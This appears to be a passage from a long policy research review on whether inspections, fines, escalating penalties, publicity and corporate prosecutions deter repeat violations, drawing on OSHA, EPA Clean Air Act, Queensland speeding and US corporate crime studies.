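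This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. OSHA didn't announce the lists, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so most managers probably didn't know their risk of inspection had gone up. The test does show that the benefit of the federal program came from actual visits.

Inspectors also point out hazards and require the employer to fix them, and some of those repairs last for years whether or not anyone still worries about a fine. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe a model in which a bad inspection surprises managers and makes them more attentive to safety in general, including hazards that no OSHA standard covers. Repairs should keep working as long as the equipment does, but attention can fade within months. If an inspection leads to both, it would have a large early effect and a smaller lasting one.

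### Inspections with and without a penalty

The evidence is weaker for penalties than for inspections because employers who receive a penalty differ from those who don't. For one thing, an inspector has found something wrong at the penalized employers.

Earlier research by Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that penalties mattered a great deal at first. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2005) estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost work time by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. A later study of Pennsylvania manufacturers from 1998 to 2005, by Amelia Haviland with Gray, Mendeloff and others (2012), found that injuries again fell after inspections with a penalty, by 19% to 24% a year for two years. Inspections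 without a penalty had no detectable effect.

A 2016 systematic review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organization, similarly found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties don't. A 2013 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses health research, was much less conclusive. According to a summary by Public Health Law Research, it found some evidence of a long-term effect but judged the studies generally weak and inconsistent.

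In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases per 100 workers, an inspection with a citation 2.2, and an inspection with a penalty 2.5. These figures are weak evidence that penalties add to the effect of inspections, because the differences mostly come from dividing the same fall in injuries by different shares of sites. Crossing the cutoff raised the share of inspected sites by 22 percentage points and the share of penalized sites by only 15, which makes the estimated effect per penalized site larger. The penalty estimate also assumes that inspections without a penalty do nothing, so it can't be evidence for that.

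The cutoffs do provide a useful test of warnings. OSHA mailed a letter to every site above an even lower injury-rate cutoff, telling the employer that its rate was high by national standards. Sites just above that cutoff later had slightly more injuries than sites just below it, and the estimate rules out all but a tiny improvement by the year after the inspection cycle. This form letter, about the mildest action a regulator can take, seems to have had no measurable effect. A warning that identifies a specific breach and sets a deadline might do better.

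### Why large sites may respond less

In the Pennsylvania study, inspections with penalties had no detectable effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees or fewer than 20. But an older study by Cooke and Gautschi found that citations cut the days lost to injury by 23% at plants with more than 200 workers. Li and Singleton suspect that regression to the mean inflated that result, because inspectors tend to visit after a year with many injuries. The Pennsylvania finding is probably more reliable, though smaller samples of large plants could have hidden a modest effect.

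Size could plausibly matter for several reasons. Large sites usually have their own safety staff, so an inspector is less likely to tell them something new. An inspector also sees a smaller part of a large site. The penalty is smaller relative to the business. At the cutoff, an inspection raised the average penalty by $6,156 in 2009 dollars, which is about $123 per worker at a site with 50 employees and $12 at a site with 500. The person who receives the citation at a large site may also be several levels below whoever controls the budget.

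If large sites have less left to fix, weak results there are not a great concern. If the penalty is too small or never reaches the right manager, the regulator needs a larger penalty or one addressed to senior management. We can't determine from the injury studies which of these explanations is correct.

### Whether other sites of the company improve

An organization that learns from an enforcement action should improve at sites the inspector never visited. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, tested this with the federal inspection lottery. For each site in a multi-site company, they counted how many of the company's other sites OSHA had drawn for inspection in the previous four years. They compared that count with the number expected from the lists and the odds of selection, so any difference was due to chance.

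One inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites by an average of 2.2% over the following four years. The reduction was 7.7% at sites in the same OSHA region (one of ten). The estimate was 12.5% at sites under the same local OSHA office, but it was not statistically significant. The same team had estimated a reduction of about 9% at the inspected site itself, so the average reduction at the company's other sites was roughly a quarter as large.

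Although injuries fall only about a quarter as much at a company's uninspected sites, those sites can account for most of the injuries prevented. Suppose a company has 20 equally dangerous sites and OSHA inspects one. If injuries fall by 9% there and by 2.2% at each of the other 19, about four-fifths of the injuries prevented are at the uninspected sites.

Sites in the same industry as the inspected one did not improve more than the company's other sites, which suggests that the company was not passing on technical advice about particular machines. Distance from the inspected site mattered much more, perhaps because regional managers spread the lesson within their own territory or because managers feared a visit from the same inspectors.

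Companies also had a reason to act because OSHA counts repeat violations across an employer's sites. A forerunner of the Severe Violator Enforcement Program gave priority to inspecting a company's other sites after a serious violation. Some of what looks like learning may therefore be a response to a real threat of enforcement against the whole company.

The team found no clear effect on other firms, even those in the same industry and postal code. The estimates all pointed toward fewer injuries, but none was statistically significant. At the paper mills, by contrast, a fine on one mill changed its neighbors' behavior. A likely reason for the difference is that few people outside a company hear about a routine safety inspection.

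### Publicity about penalties

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) tested what happens when other firms hear about a penalty. From 2009, OSHA had a policy of issuing a press release when a penalty exceeded a threshold, usually around $40,000. Employers just below the threshold had broken the rules about as badly and paid almost as much, but got much less publicity. Johnson used this difference to estimate the effect of a press release on nearby workplaces in the same industry, and found that they committed substantially fewer violations. He calculated that OSHA would need about 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

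The improvement was at employers that the press release didn't name, so it is an example of general deterrence. This effect makes publicity an extremely cheap way to improve safety across an industry, but it isn't evidence that naming a company stops that company from offending again. Publicity might add little for the named employer, which already knows about its own penalty, while other employers may learn for the first time what penalties OSHA is willing to impose.

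A penalty may still give the named employer a lasting reason to comply. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA inspections to confidential Census records and compared fined plants with similar plants that OSHA inspected but didn't fine. Plants with fines above $100 per worker paid new hires about 4.4% more afterward, which Watson attributes to a damaged reputation. Unlike the fine, that cost continues for as long as job applicants remember the penalty. But Watson didn't separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine, and the study measured jobs, pay and plant closures, not safety.

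### Recent evidence on fines and inspection numbers

Watson's other findings help explain why a small penalty can change conduct. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5% more people than unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Watson suggests that managers often overlook safety improvements that would pay for themselves, so an inspector who forces them to make one leaves the plant better off. If so, managers have no reason to undo the improvement once the regulator stops looking, and it should last.

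At plants fined more than $100 per worker, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%. Watson argues that large fines tend to be for hazards that are expensive to fix, so these plants have the most to gain from letting standards slip again. Their higher closure rate also complicates any count of repeat violations, because a closed plant can't violate again. The distortion should be small, though, because closures were rare. Watson's figures imply a baseline closure rate of about 1%.

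The federal program worked through inspections, so recent inspection numbers matter. *Workplace Safety & Health Enforcement Falls to Lowest Levels in Decades*, by the workers' advocacy group NELP, reports that OSHA averaged 32,610 inspections a year in the first three years of the first Trump administration, compared with 38,092 under Obama. If each lost inspection would have prevented 2.4 serious injuries, one year's shortfall would lead to about 13,000 additional serious injuries over the following five years. The true number is probably lower, because the lottery sites were unusually dangerous and most inspections are at other sites.

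Better targeting could make up for a cut of that size, about 14%. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used a statistical model to pick the sites where a visit would help most. Sending inspectors to the sites with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. In May 2025, the Department of Labor (2025) updated the Site-Specific Targeting program to choose workplaces using injury data from 2021 to 2023. If OSHA again applies fixed cutoffs and releases the lists, researchers could use them to follow newly inspected sites long enough to measure how the effect changes each year.

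## Tougher treatment for persistent violators

Many regulators rank organizations by their record of violations, and inspect and fine the worst more heavily. This is escalation, which economists often call dynamic enforcement. It is regulators' most direct attempt to stop repeat failures. The evidence suggests that it works, but that treating the worst violators even more harshly adds little.

### Why the first penalty might be low

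The regulator pays lawyers and negotiators to impose fines, and it loses political support if it drives a factory out of business over a small leak. So it wants as much compliance as it can get for each dollar of fines.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studied this problem in US air pollution control. In a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues use a two-period example to show why a regulator might hold back at first. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an inspector finds a faulty valve. A repair costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time, and the inspector will be back next quarter.

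- If the regulator fines the plant at every visit that finds the fault, the plant pays the first fine whatever it does. Only the second fine gives it a reason to make the repair, and that fine must exceed $125,000. A plant that makes the repair still pays about $150,000 in fines on average.
- If the regulator fines only a fault that is still there next quarter, the fine must again exceed $125,000, but a plant that makes the repair pays about $25,000 on average.
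- If the regulator fines only plants that haven't attempted a repair, a fine just over $100,000 is enough, and nobody pays it.

The plant makes the repair in every case. But the example begins after the valve has failed, so it leaves out the drawback that a lenient start gives plants less reason to avoid the first violation.

Escalation can also stretch a limited fine. The economist Winston Harrington showed this in 1988 with a model that Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, adapts. The regulator puts plants into an ordinary group and a strict group. A plant in the strict group returns to the ordinary one when an inspector finds it in compliance. While it is in the strict group, it will pay up to this much per period to comply:

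$$L = P_2F_2 + \frac{P_2\,\beta\,(P_2F_2 - P_1F_1)}{1-(1-P_1u)\beta}$$

P is the chance of an inspection and F is the fine, with 1 marking the ordinary group and 2 the strict group. A violation in the ordinary group moves the plant to the strict group with probability u. The plant gives the next period a weight of β relative to this one. The first term is the fine the plant expects now, and the second is the value of escaping from the strict group.

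Suppose plants in the ordinary group face a 10% chance of inspection and a $10,000 fine, plants in the strict group face a 40% chance and a $50,000 fine, u is 50% and β is 0.95. A plant in the strict group expects to pay $20,000 in fines per period, but it will spend up to about $94,000 to comply.

In this model, plants with moderate compliance costs comply only while they are in the strict group. They violate again once they return to the ordinary group, so the plants that respond to escalation are repeat offenders. This cycle should be weaker where compliance means a lasting repair, because undoing the repair would save little.

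### How a plant becomes a high-priority violator

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA and the states sort plants by status. These were the rules from 2007 to 2013, the period that Blundell and colleagues studied:

1. A plant in compliance gets routine inspections.
2. If an inspection or the plant's own report reveals a violation, the plant becomes an ordinary violator. It faces more inspections and possible fines until it has resolved the violation.
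3. If the violation meets one of a list of criteria, the plant becomes a high-priority violator, which brings still more inspections, higher fines and deadlines. The criteria include operating without certain permits and being a "chronic or recalcitrant violator".
4. To leave high-priority status, the plant must resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would never have put it there.

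| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Quarters with an investment in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8% | $40 | Not counted |
| Ordinary violator | 23% | $610 | 5% |
| High-priority violator | 40% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The averages include quarters without a fine. Only 4.2% of the 107,705 plants were ever high-priority violators, and 88.4% were in compliance throughout.

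Blundell and colleagues give the example of a large oil refinery in Texas with a record of minor violations. In 2011, during work to improve efficiency, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other organic compounds, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. In 2012 it had a minor release much like its earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large because of its high-priority status. More releases and heavier fines followed until the refinery made two investments, including an upgrade of many of its emissions monitors. In 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

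A single accident put the refinery in the strict group, so "high-priority" doesn't always mean "persistent". Of the high-priority violators that invested, 25% were still high-priority the next quarter, 26% had become ordinary violators and 49% were in compliance.

### Pollution with and without escalation

To estimate the effect of escalation, Blundell and colleagues modeled a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now but makes future inspections, fines and high-priority status less likely. They used 2.3 million quarterly records to estimate what burdens from investments, inspections and high-priority status would explain plants' actual decisions, and let these burdens differ between plants. For the most common type, about 44% of plants, an investment is as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as a $37,400 fine, and a quarter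 in high-priority status as a $5,600 fine.

They then changed the fines in the model and let the plants respond:

| Policy | Plants in high-priority status | Fines per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
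| Fines for high-priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

If the regulator did not treat persistent violators more harshly, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines. Keeping pollution where it was would then require the regulator to collect 519% more in fines. But doubling the fines for high-priority violators would cut damage by only 3.3%.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The standard error on the $4.04 million figure is $1.19 million, so the increase in damage could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 300%. The study also lacked quarterly pollution readings for most plants, so it used averages by status. If high-priority violators are dirtier partly because they are bigger, the model exaggerates how much pollution rises when more plants enter that status. But the data also miss small improvements in how plants operate,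 which the authors think could lead them to understate the value of escalation.

Escalation helps a regulator keep fines low, but a regulator would do better without it if imposing fines cost nothing. When violators in the model are fined for the full damage of their extra pollution, damage falls by 13.7%, but fines rise to 173 times their actual level.

### Florida's tougher penalties

In June 2012, the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency and found its penalties for high-priority violations inadequate. Florida then raised penalties for high-priority violators but not for ordinary ones. Blundell compared factories in Florida with those in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina before and after the review.

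Plants with a past violation but no high-priority one improved the most, although their own penalties hadn't changed. The share of these plants out of compliance fell by 9.4 percentage points from about 22%, a 43% reduction, compared with a 31% reduction among plants with a past high-priority violation. Plants with clean records hardly changed, since almost all were already complying. Some of the worst plants would have improved anyway through regression to the mean, but the comparison plants had similar records, which should remove most of that effect.

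This is what escalation theory predicts, because an ordinary violator has reason to fear tougher treatment if it offends again. It is some of the best evidence that a threat aimed at persistent violators also deters those who might become persistent.

However, compliance rose within a year of the review, while average fines for high-priority violators did not rise until 2014. Blundell attributes the delay to the time it takes to settle a penalty. Inspections and emissions tests increased sooner, in 2013, so plants may have been reacting to closer monitoring. Emissions also fell by roughly 31% across Florida's plants, a large drop compared with the 0.4 percentage point rise in overall compliance. The emissions data cover mostly larger plants, which may explain part of the difference.

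Blundell also points out that the study can't separate escalation from a general rise in penalties. Plants that were more likely to violate faced both steeper escalation and a higher expected fine. A clean test would change how much the penalty depends on a plant's record while keeping the average penalty the same.

EPA also had a watch list for high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and the names on it were public from late 2011. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimates that a plant's first listing cut its probability of violating by 10 to 15 percentage points. EPA abolished the list in 2014.

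### The case for watching infrequent violators

Shimshack and Ward (2018) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*. They followed 1,001 large industrial plants that discharged wastewater in 29 states from 2000 to 2006, and counted only serious violations. About a fifth of the plants were frequent violators, defined as having violations in at least four months. These plants were in violation in 13% of months, compared with 0.4% for the rest. The average penalty per violation, including the many violations that drew no penalty, was $3,076 for frequent violators and $498 for the others.

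As in their paper mill studies, they used recent fines on other plants in the state to measure how tough the regulator seemed. They found that an additional dollar of sanctions prevents more than ten times as many violations when the regulator aims it at infrequent violators than at frequent ones.

This is because a threat costs the regulator money only when the regulator has to carry it out. Suppose the regulator raises the expected penalty by $100 per violation for 1,000 plants. If all the plants are frequent violators, the paper's estimates imply that the increase prevents about 4.5 violations a year and requires about $143,000 in extra fines, or about $32,000 per violation prevented. If they are all infrequent violators, it prevents about 1.4 violations a year and requires $4,200 in extra fines, or $3,000 per violation prevented. Frequent violators respond more to each extra dollar, but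 they violate about 30 times as often, so the regulator has to fine them far more often.

The result depends on two assumptions. Shimshack and Ward assume that the regulator's costs rise in proportion to the size of the fine. If a $20,000 fine takes no more work than a $10,000 one, raising fines on frequent violators would cost the regulator less than they calculate. They also assume that the regulator finds out about violations at little cost, which is reasonable for plants that report their own discharges.

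I don't think the two findings conflict much. Shimshack and Ward ask where to spend the next dollar in a system where frequent violators already pay six times as much per violation. Blundell and colleagues ask what would happen if escalation disappeared. Both papers broadly agree that steeper escalation would do little good. Shimshack and Ward also say explicitly that they are not proposing equal or higher penalties for infrequent violators.

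The papers disagree about whom a heavy fine deters. Shimshack and Ward put each plant permanently in one group, so they assume that infrequent violators aren't deterred by the prospect of becoming frequent ones. If the Florida results are right, that prospect deters ordinary violators considerably, and Shimshack and Ward's calculation misses part of the benefit of fining persistent offenders. The papers also measure different outcomes. Shimshack and Ward treat all serious violations as equal, while Blundell and colleagues measure damage, which is highest at high-priority plants.

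The kind of repair may also matter. Wastewater plants can usually improve quickly through better maintenance and training, while the air pollution model concerns large, one-off investments. A modest penalty may be enough to get a manager's attention but not to justify a $450,000 investment.

Neither paper tests the obvious compromise, which is to raise the penalty for ordinary violators somewhat and leave the top of the ladder alone.

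### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

In workplace safety, the equivalent of high-priority status is OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program, but there is much less evidence about its effects. OSHA started the program in June 2010 to replace one that the Labor Department's inspector general had found ineffective at identifying and dealing with the worst employers. In August 2012, OSHA set out how an employer could get out of the program.

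In early 2013 OSHA published its own evaluation of the program's first 18 months and said the program was "off to a strong start", according to ISHN's *OSHA gives its SVEP a passing grade* (2013). Construction firms and small companies were overrepresented in the 191 inspections it covered.

Eighteen months is too short to show whether employers stopped offending, and 191 inspections would barely be enough to detect even a halving of the violation rate. Construction firms are also hard to follow because building sites close when the job is done. One search found no independent study of whether these employers reoffended less, though it could easily have missed one. The program is evidence that regulators believe in escalation, but so far it provides very little evidence that escalation works.

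### Fines and penalty points in Queensland

Speeding penalties provide a cleaner test of escalation. On July 1, 2022, the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines and increased the penalty points for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit from one to three. A driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their license.

*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after that date. Among those caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the share who reoffended within a year fell 4.6 percentage points from 34.8%, a 13% reduction. Drivers at other speeds paid higher fines but got no extra points, and reoffended about as often as before.

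Drivers caught on June 30 and on July 1 faced the same fines for any later offense. They differed only in the fine they had just paid and the points they had just received. As deterrence theory predicts, the larger fine alone, once paid, made little difference. Extra points bring drivers closer to losing their licenses, which gives them more to lose from another offense.

The points may not account for all of the improvement, because the same drivers also had the largest percentage increase in fines, from A$183 to A$431. Fines for the other groups in the study rose by about 40% to 70%. A fine may have to more than double before drivers notice.

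The result applies to organizations only in part. Companies are probably at least as calculating as drivers, so the logic that a sanction should raise the cost of the next offense ought to carry over. But several features of the Queensland system are hard to copy:

- The points lead to the loss of a license, which is worse for most drivers than another fine. An equivalent for companies would be the loss of a permit or of the right to sell a product. Points that lead only to a somewhat larger fine would be a weaker threat.
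- Cameras caught more than 740,000 speeding offenses in 2022, so drivers can expect their points to add up. A company that a regulator sanctions once a decade would never reach the limit.
- The driver who gets the points is the person who has to slow down. In a company, the legal department may receive the sanction while an engineering team makes the decisions.

Escalation also gives offenders a reason to put the violation on someone else's record. In Queensland, a car's owner can name another person as the driver. Mobile cameras often photograph the car from behind, which makes a false name harder to disprove. After the change, owners caught by mobile cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit named another driver roughly 30% to 60% more often. However, the base rate was under 2%, and the estimate is not statistically significant in the study's main specification. Some of the people named were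 presumably the real drivers.

Companies have more ways than drivers to avoid tougher treatment for repeat violations. Blundell cites research by Rijal and Khanna, who found that when a plant becomes a high-priority violator, its parent company shifts pollution to its other plants. In Florida, plants whose parent company had a factory in another state improved by about 7 percentage points less than other plants with past violations. A regulator that keeps a separate record for each site could see violations stop at one plant and miss that the company has continued them at another.

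## Fines, settlements and convictions of large companies

Critics of corporate prosecution often say that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Fines averaging $48,000 changed how paper mills behaved, but a global bank might barely notice a much larger fine. The evidence on large companies broadly fits the critics' view, although it is weaker than the evidence on pollution or injuries because nobody regularly measures corporate crime.

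### Fines relative to the size of the company

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) studied US federal criminal cases against publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2018, including cases that ended in a settlement. After merging cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 cases against 272 parent companies. Prosecutors had brought more than one case against 51 of these companies (19%).

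The repeat offenders paid larger fines in dollars, but they were also much larger companies:

| Average fine | Repeat offenders | One-time offenders |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $256 million | $122 million |
| As a share of assets | 0.22% | 16.84% |
| As a share of revenue | 0.55% | 19.28% |
| As a share of market value | 0.42% | 19.67% |

The gap in the last three rows is probably exaggerated, because a few tiny companies can dominate an average of percentages. For example, one company fined twenty times its assets would add nine percentage points to the average for the 221 one-time offenders. Medians would be more informative.

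A fine also doesn't have to be large relative to the company to deter. In the standard theory, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the gain from the crime, whatever the company's size. Lund and Sarin reply that larger companies can do more harm and have to spend more on preventing crime, so fines should generally grow with size. Their argument is plausible for a bank that cheats its customers, since a larger bank has more customers to cheat, but less convincing for a bribe to win a single contract.

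US sentencing guidelines set corporate fines by the seriousness of the offense and the company's culpability, and reduce them for cooperation and for an effective compliance program. They make no adjustment for the chance of detection. Prosecutors often settle for less than the guidelines recommend. Law professor Kaleb Byars found that about two-thirds of the 39 deferred prosecution agreements from 2021 to 2024 set a penalty below the bottom of the guideline range (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*).

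Companies paid less, relative to their assets or revenue, for their second and later offenses than for their first. This is the most worrying finding for repeat failures, and the opposite of how the EPA escalates penalties against polluters. Lund and Sarin suggest that the later crimes may be unrelated to the first, that companies may get better at negotiating, or that prosecutors may be unwilling to go above a certain total. Companies also grow, so a fine of the same size becomes a smaller percentage of their assets.

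Fines are only part of what a case costs a company, so comparing them with its assets understates the total. Walmart agreed to pay $137 million when it settled a foreign bribery case in 2019, but it estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on internal investigations and compliance improvements.

### Who pays and who decides

Even a huge fine may not punish the employees who broke the law. Shareholders pay it, often years later, when those employees may already have collected bonuses or promotions. Lund and Sarin note that a company's share price usually falls when prosecutors file charges but soon recovers, so shareholders have little reason to demand changes.

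Prosecutors seldom charge the individuals. Brandon Garrett, the law professor whose data Lund and Sarin used, found that only 34% of deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 came with a prosecution of any individual, and most of those individuals were low-level employees. (A non-prosecution agreement is similar to a deferred prosecution agreement, except that prosecutors never file charges in court.)

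Lund and Sarin recommend making it easier to prosecute executives who knowingly let their subordinates commit crimes. Their data can't show that this would work, because they did not compare companies whose executives faced charges with those whose executives did not. They base the recommendation on the theory that punishment deters best when it falls on the person who made the decision.

### Is corporate crime rising?

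Lund and Sarin looked for signs of misconduct that don't depend on prosecutors. They used three sources:

- Reports that financial institutions must file with the US Treasury about suspicious transactions, limited to those that named an insider as a suspect.
- Customers' complaints about financial companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
- Whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

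Consumer complaints and whistleblower reports rose during the 2010s, except for complaints about mortgages. But people may have become more likely to report misconduct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the SEC's whistleblower program were both new in 2011, and whistleblowers can earn 10% to 30% of what the SEC recovers in large cases. Lund and Sarin argue that growing awareness would have raised every kind of complaint, so the fall in mortgage complaints suggests that the data also reflect real misconduct. Their argument is reasonable, but the fall is not strong evidence, because fewer borrowers were falling behind on their mortgages, which could also explain it.

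They also found that the share of prosecutions involving repeat offenders rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some of this growth would happen even if companies' behavior didn't change, because the data start in 2001 and no case that year can count as a repeat. If a fixed group of companies each had a 5% chance of prosecution every year, 37% of cases in 2010 and 51% in 2015 would involve a company with an earlier case in the data.

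The real jump in 2011 was too sudden for this to be the whole explanation. A change in prosecutors' priorities could also have contributed. They had rarely pursued banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but in 2015 financial institutions paid nearly $7 billion of the $9 billion in corporate criminal penalties. Repeated cases against the same few banks would quickly raise the share of repeat offenders.

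A count of repeat offenses by settlement date can't distinguish companies that committed new crimes after a penalty from companies that later settled cases over earlier crimes. HSBC, one of the best-known repeat offenders, paid $1.9 billion over money laundering in 2012 and entered into a deferred prosecution agreement. It then settled a currency fraud case in 2018 and a tax evasion case in 2019. According to the Justice Department's announcements of those settlements, the currency fraud happened in 2010 and 2011 and the tax scheme ran from 2000 to 2010, so the 2012 penalty couldn't have deterred either one.

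### Four counts of repeat offenders

The share of companies that reoffend depends heavily on which companies and which offenses the researchers include.

*How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) reports that the Justice Department and the SEC had prosecuted 240 companies, 13 of them twice, under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials.

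Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher treatment of corporate crime, counted more broadly. Its report *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019) identified 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case of any kind after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. These companies accounted for 78 of the 535 such agreements that prosecutors had signed since 1992. If every other company had just one, the agreements covered about 495 companies, and the repeat rate was about 8%. Excluding the 81 agreements from a special program for Swiss banks would raise it to roughly 9%.

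*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023), a working paper on US public companies, covers 212 agreements and guilty pleas involving 184 companies, 22 of which had more than one.

| Source | Companies | What counts as a repeat | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's General Counsel | 240 prosecuted for foreign bribery | A second foreign bribery case | 5% |
| Claypool | About 495 with a deferred or non-prosecution agreement | Any later federal criminal case | About 8% |
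| Shirley | 184 US public companies, 2001–2018 | A second agreement or guilty plea | 12% |
| Lund and Sarin | 272 US and foreign public companies, 2001–2018 | A second prosecution of any kind | 19% |

Each rate could be correct for what it measures. The bribery count is the lowest because it has the narrowest definition of a repeat. Unlike Shirley, Lund and Sarin include foreign companies, among them several European banks with long records.

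These rates alone don't show whether the penalties worked, but Shirley's data allow a crude comparison with other companies. Prosecutors settled about 12 cases a year with US public companies, of which there were roughly 7,500, so an average company had about a 0.15% chance of settling a case each year. Companies that had already settled once were prosecuted again at a rate of at least 0.7% a year, more than four times as high.

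The prosecuted companies were different to begin with, so this doesn't mean that prosecution made them worse. By Shirley's figures, they had nearly eight times the assets of other public companies. Size alone can raise the repeat rate a great deal. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of an offense in some period and then merge without changing their conduct, the merged company has a 65% chance of at least one. Claypool reports that 36 of the 38 repeat offenders had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. That could be because fines don't deter very large companies, or because such companies have more employees who might break the law.

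### Deferred prosecution or a guilty plea

A company that pleads guilty gets a criminal record and can lose licenses and government contracts as a result, but prosecutors usually do not supervise it afterward. A deferred prosecution agreement avoids the record, but the company typically has to improve its compliance program and spend two or three years under supervision. In theory, either could be the better deterrent.

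Shirley's paper makes the most direct comparison. It covers 127 deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 guilty pleas, and compares each company's conduct before and after its first case. It adjusts for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them. The table shows the change in the chance of each outcome in a given year, in percentage points.

| Outcome | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Could the difference be chance? |
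|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that prosecutors punished | −14 | +2 | Unlikely (p = 0.04) |
| Accounting misconduct that the SEC punished | −8 | 0 | Possibly (p = 0.12) |
| Violation of other regulations | +7 | 0 | Possibly (p = 0.12) |
| Accounts restated because of fraud, irregularities or SEC involvement | +3 | +6 | Easily (p = 0.31) |

Shirley concludes that agreements deter serious misconduct but not regulatory violations, and finds no clear additional effect from any particular term of the agreements, including outside monitors.

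The 14-point fall in crime is much weaker evidence than it seems. Every company is in the sample because it committed a crime before its first settlement, so only the years before the settlement are certain to include crimes. Some of the fall is therefore regression to the mean. The data also end in 2018, and Shirley estimates that punishment usually comes two to four years after the misconduct ends, so some crimes from the last few years of the sample will be missing.

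Both problems also affect guilty pleas, yet crime did not fall after them. The type of crime may explain the difference. Of the 43 foreign bribery cases, 38 ended in an agreement, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in a guilty plea. A bribery scheme can last for years and an illegal discharge may last a day, so companies with agreements probably had more criminal years beforehand and therefore a larger possible decline. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the estimated falls were similar, at 18 points after an agreement and 21 after a guilty plea. That comparison includes only 18 guilty pleas, so it is also inconclusive.

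*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, a preliminary paper by De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), examined whether deferred prosecution agreements are the gentler option by comparing 109 companies that had them with 496 companies that a government agency had taken to court. By the end of the third year, share returns were about 21 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements, and growth in sales and employment was about 11 points lower.

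If these figures are right, an agreement is a substantial penalty. But the 496 court cases are not all criminal convictions, so the paper doesn't compare agreements with guilty pleas alone. When De Franco and colleagues compared the companies with similar ones that had no case, the shortfall in share returns was no longer statistically significant after the first year, although the shortfall in sales was large. Lower sales could be a sign of reform, because the most common offense was bribery or kickbacks, and a company that stops paying bribes will probably lose some contracts.

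Whether a case ends in a guilty plea or a settlement agreement may matter less than the debate suggests. Alexander and Arlen (2018), in *Does Conviction Matter?*, point out that a case damages a company's reputation when it gives customers and suppliers new reasons to expect harm from dealing with the company. Customers and suppliers can learn the same facts from either outcome.

### What happens when a company breaks its agreement

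A deferred prosecution agreement should work like the Queensland penalty points, by raising the penalty for the next offense. This requires prosecutors to punish breaches, but Claypool found that they had done so in only seven of the 535 agreements, extending four agreements and prosecuting three companies.

Most companies presumably kept their promises, so the seven should be compared with the number of breaches. Twelve of the 38 repeat offenders faced a new federal criminal case before their earlier agreement expired, and another nine did within 18 months after it expired. According to Claypool, prosecutors held none of these 21 companies accountable for an apparent breach. Some of the 21 may not have breached anything, since the later cases could concern older conduct, as HSBC's did. Still, this record would give a company little reason to fear that prosecutors would revive the old charges.

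This is probably the best evidence for the "cost of business" view. It shows that the penalty for a repeat offense was often no worse than for the first, but it doesn't show that companies ignore penalties.

### Penalties alone and in combination

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the studies into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections), and multiple treatments. The analysis grew out of a 2014 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which organizes systematic reviews of research on social policy.

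Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies' offending. Regulatory policy had a significant effect, but the result varied with the type of study. Only the studies of multiple treatments found a consistent deterrent effect on both companies and individuals.

The "multiple treatments" category covers studies that examined more than one kind of measure, such as inspections together with fines, so it does not describe a standard package that a regulator could copy. An agency that inspects, educates and fines probably also has more money and better staff than one that only fines, so effects attributed to the mixture may come from the quality of the agency.

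The result for punitive sanctions doesn't mean that fines fail, because most of the underlying studies compare companies at one point in time. Such comparisons make penalties look useless or harmful when regulators target the worst offenders. The paper mill studies are better evidence because they followed the same plants for years.

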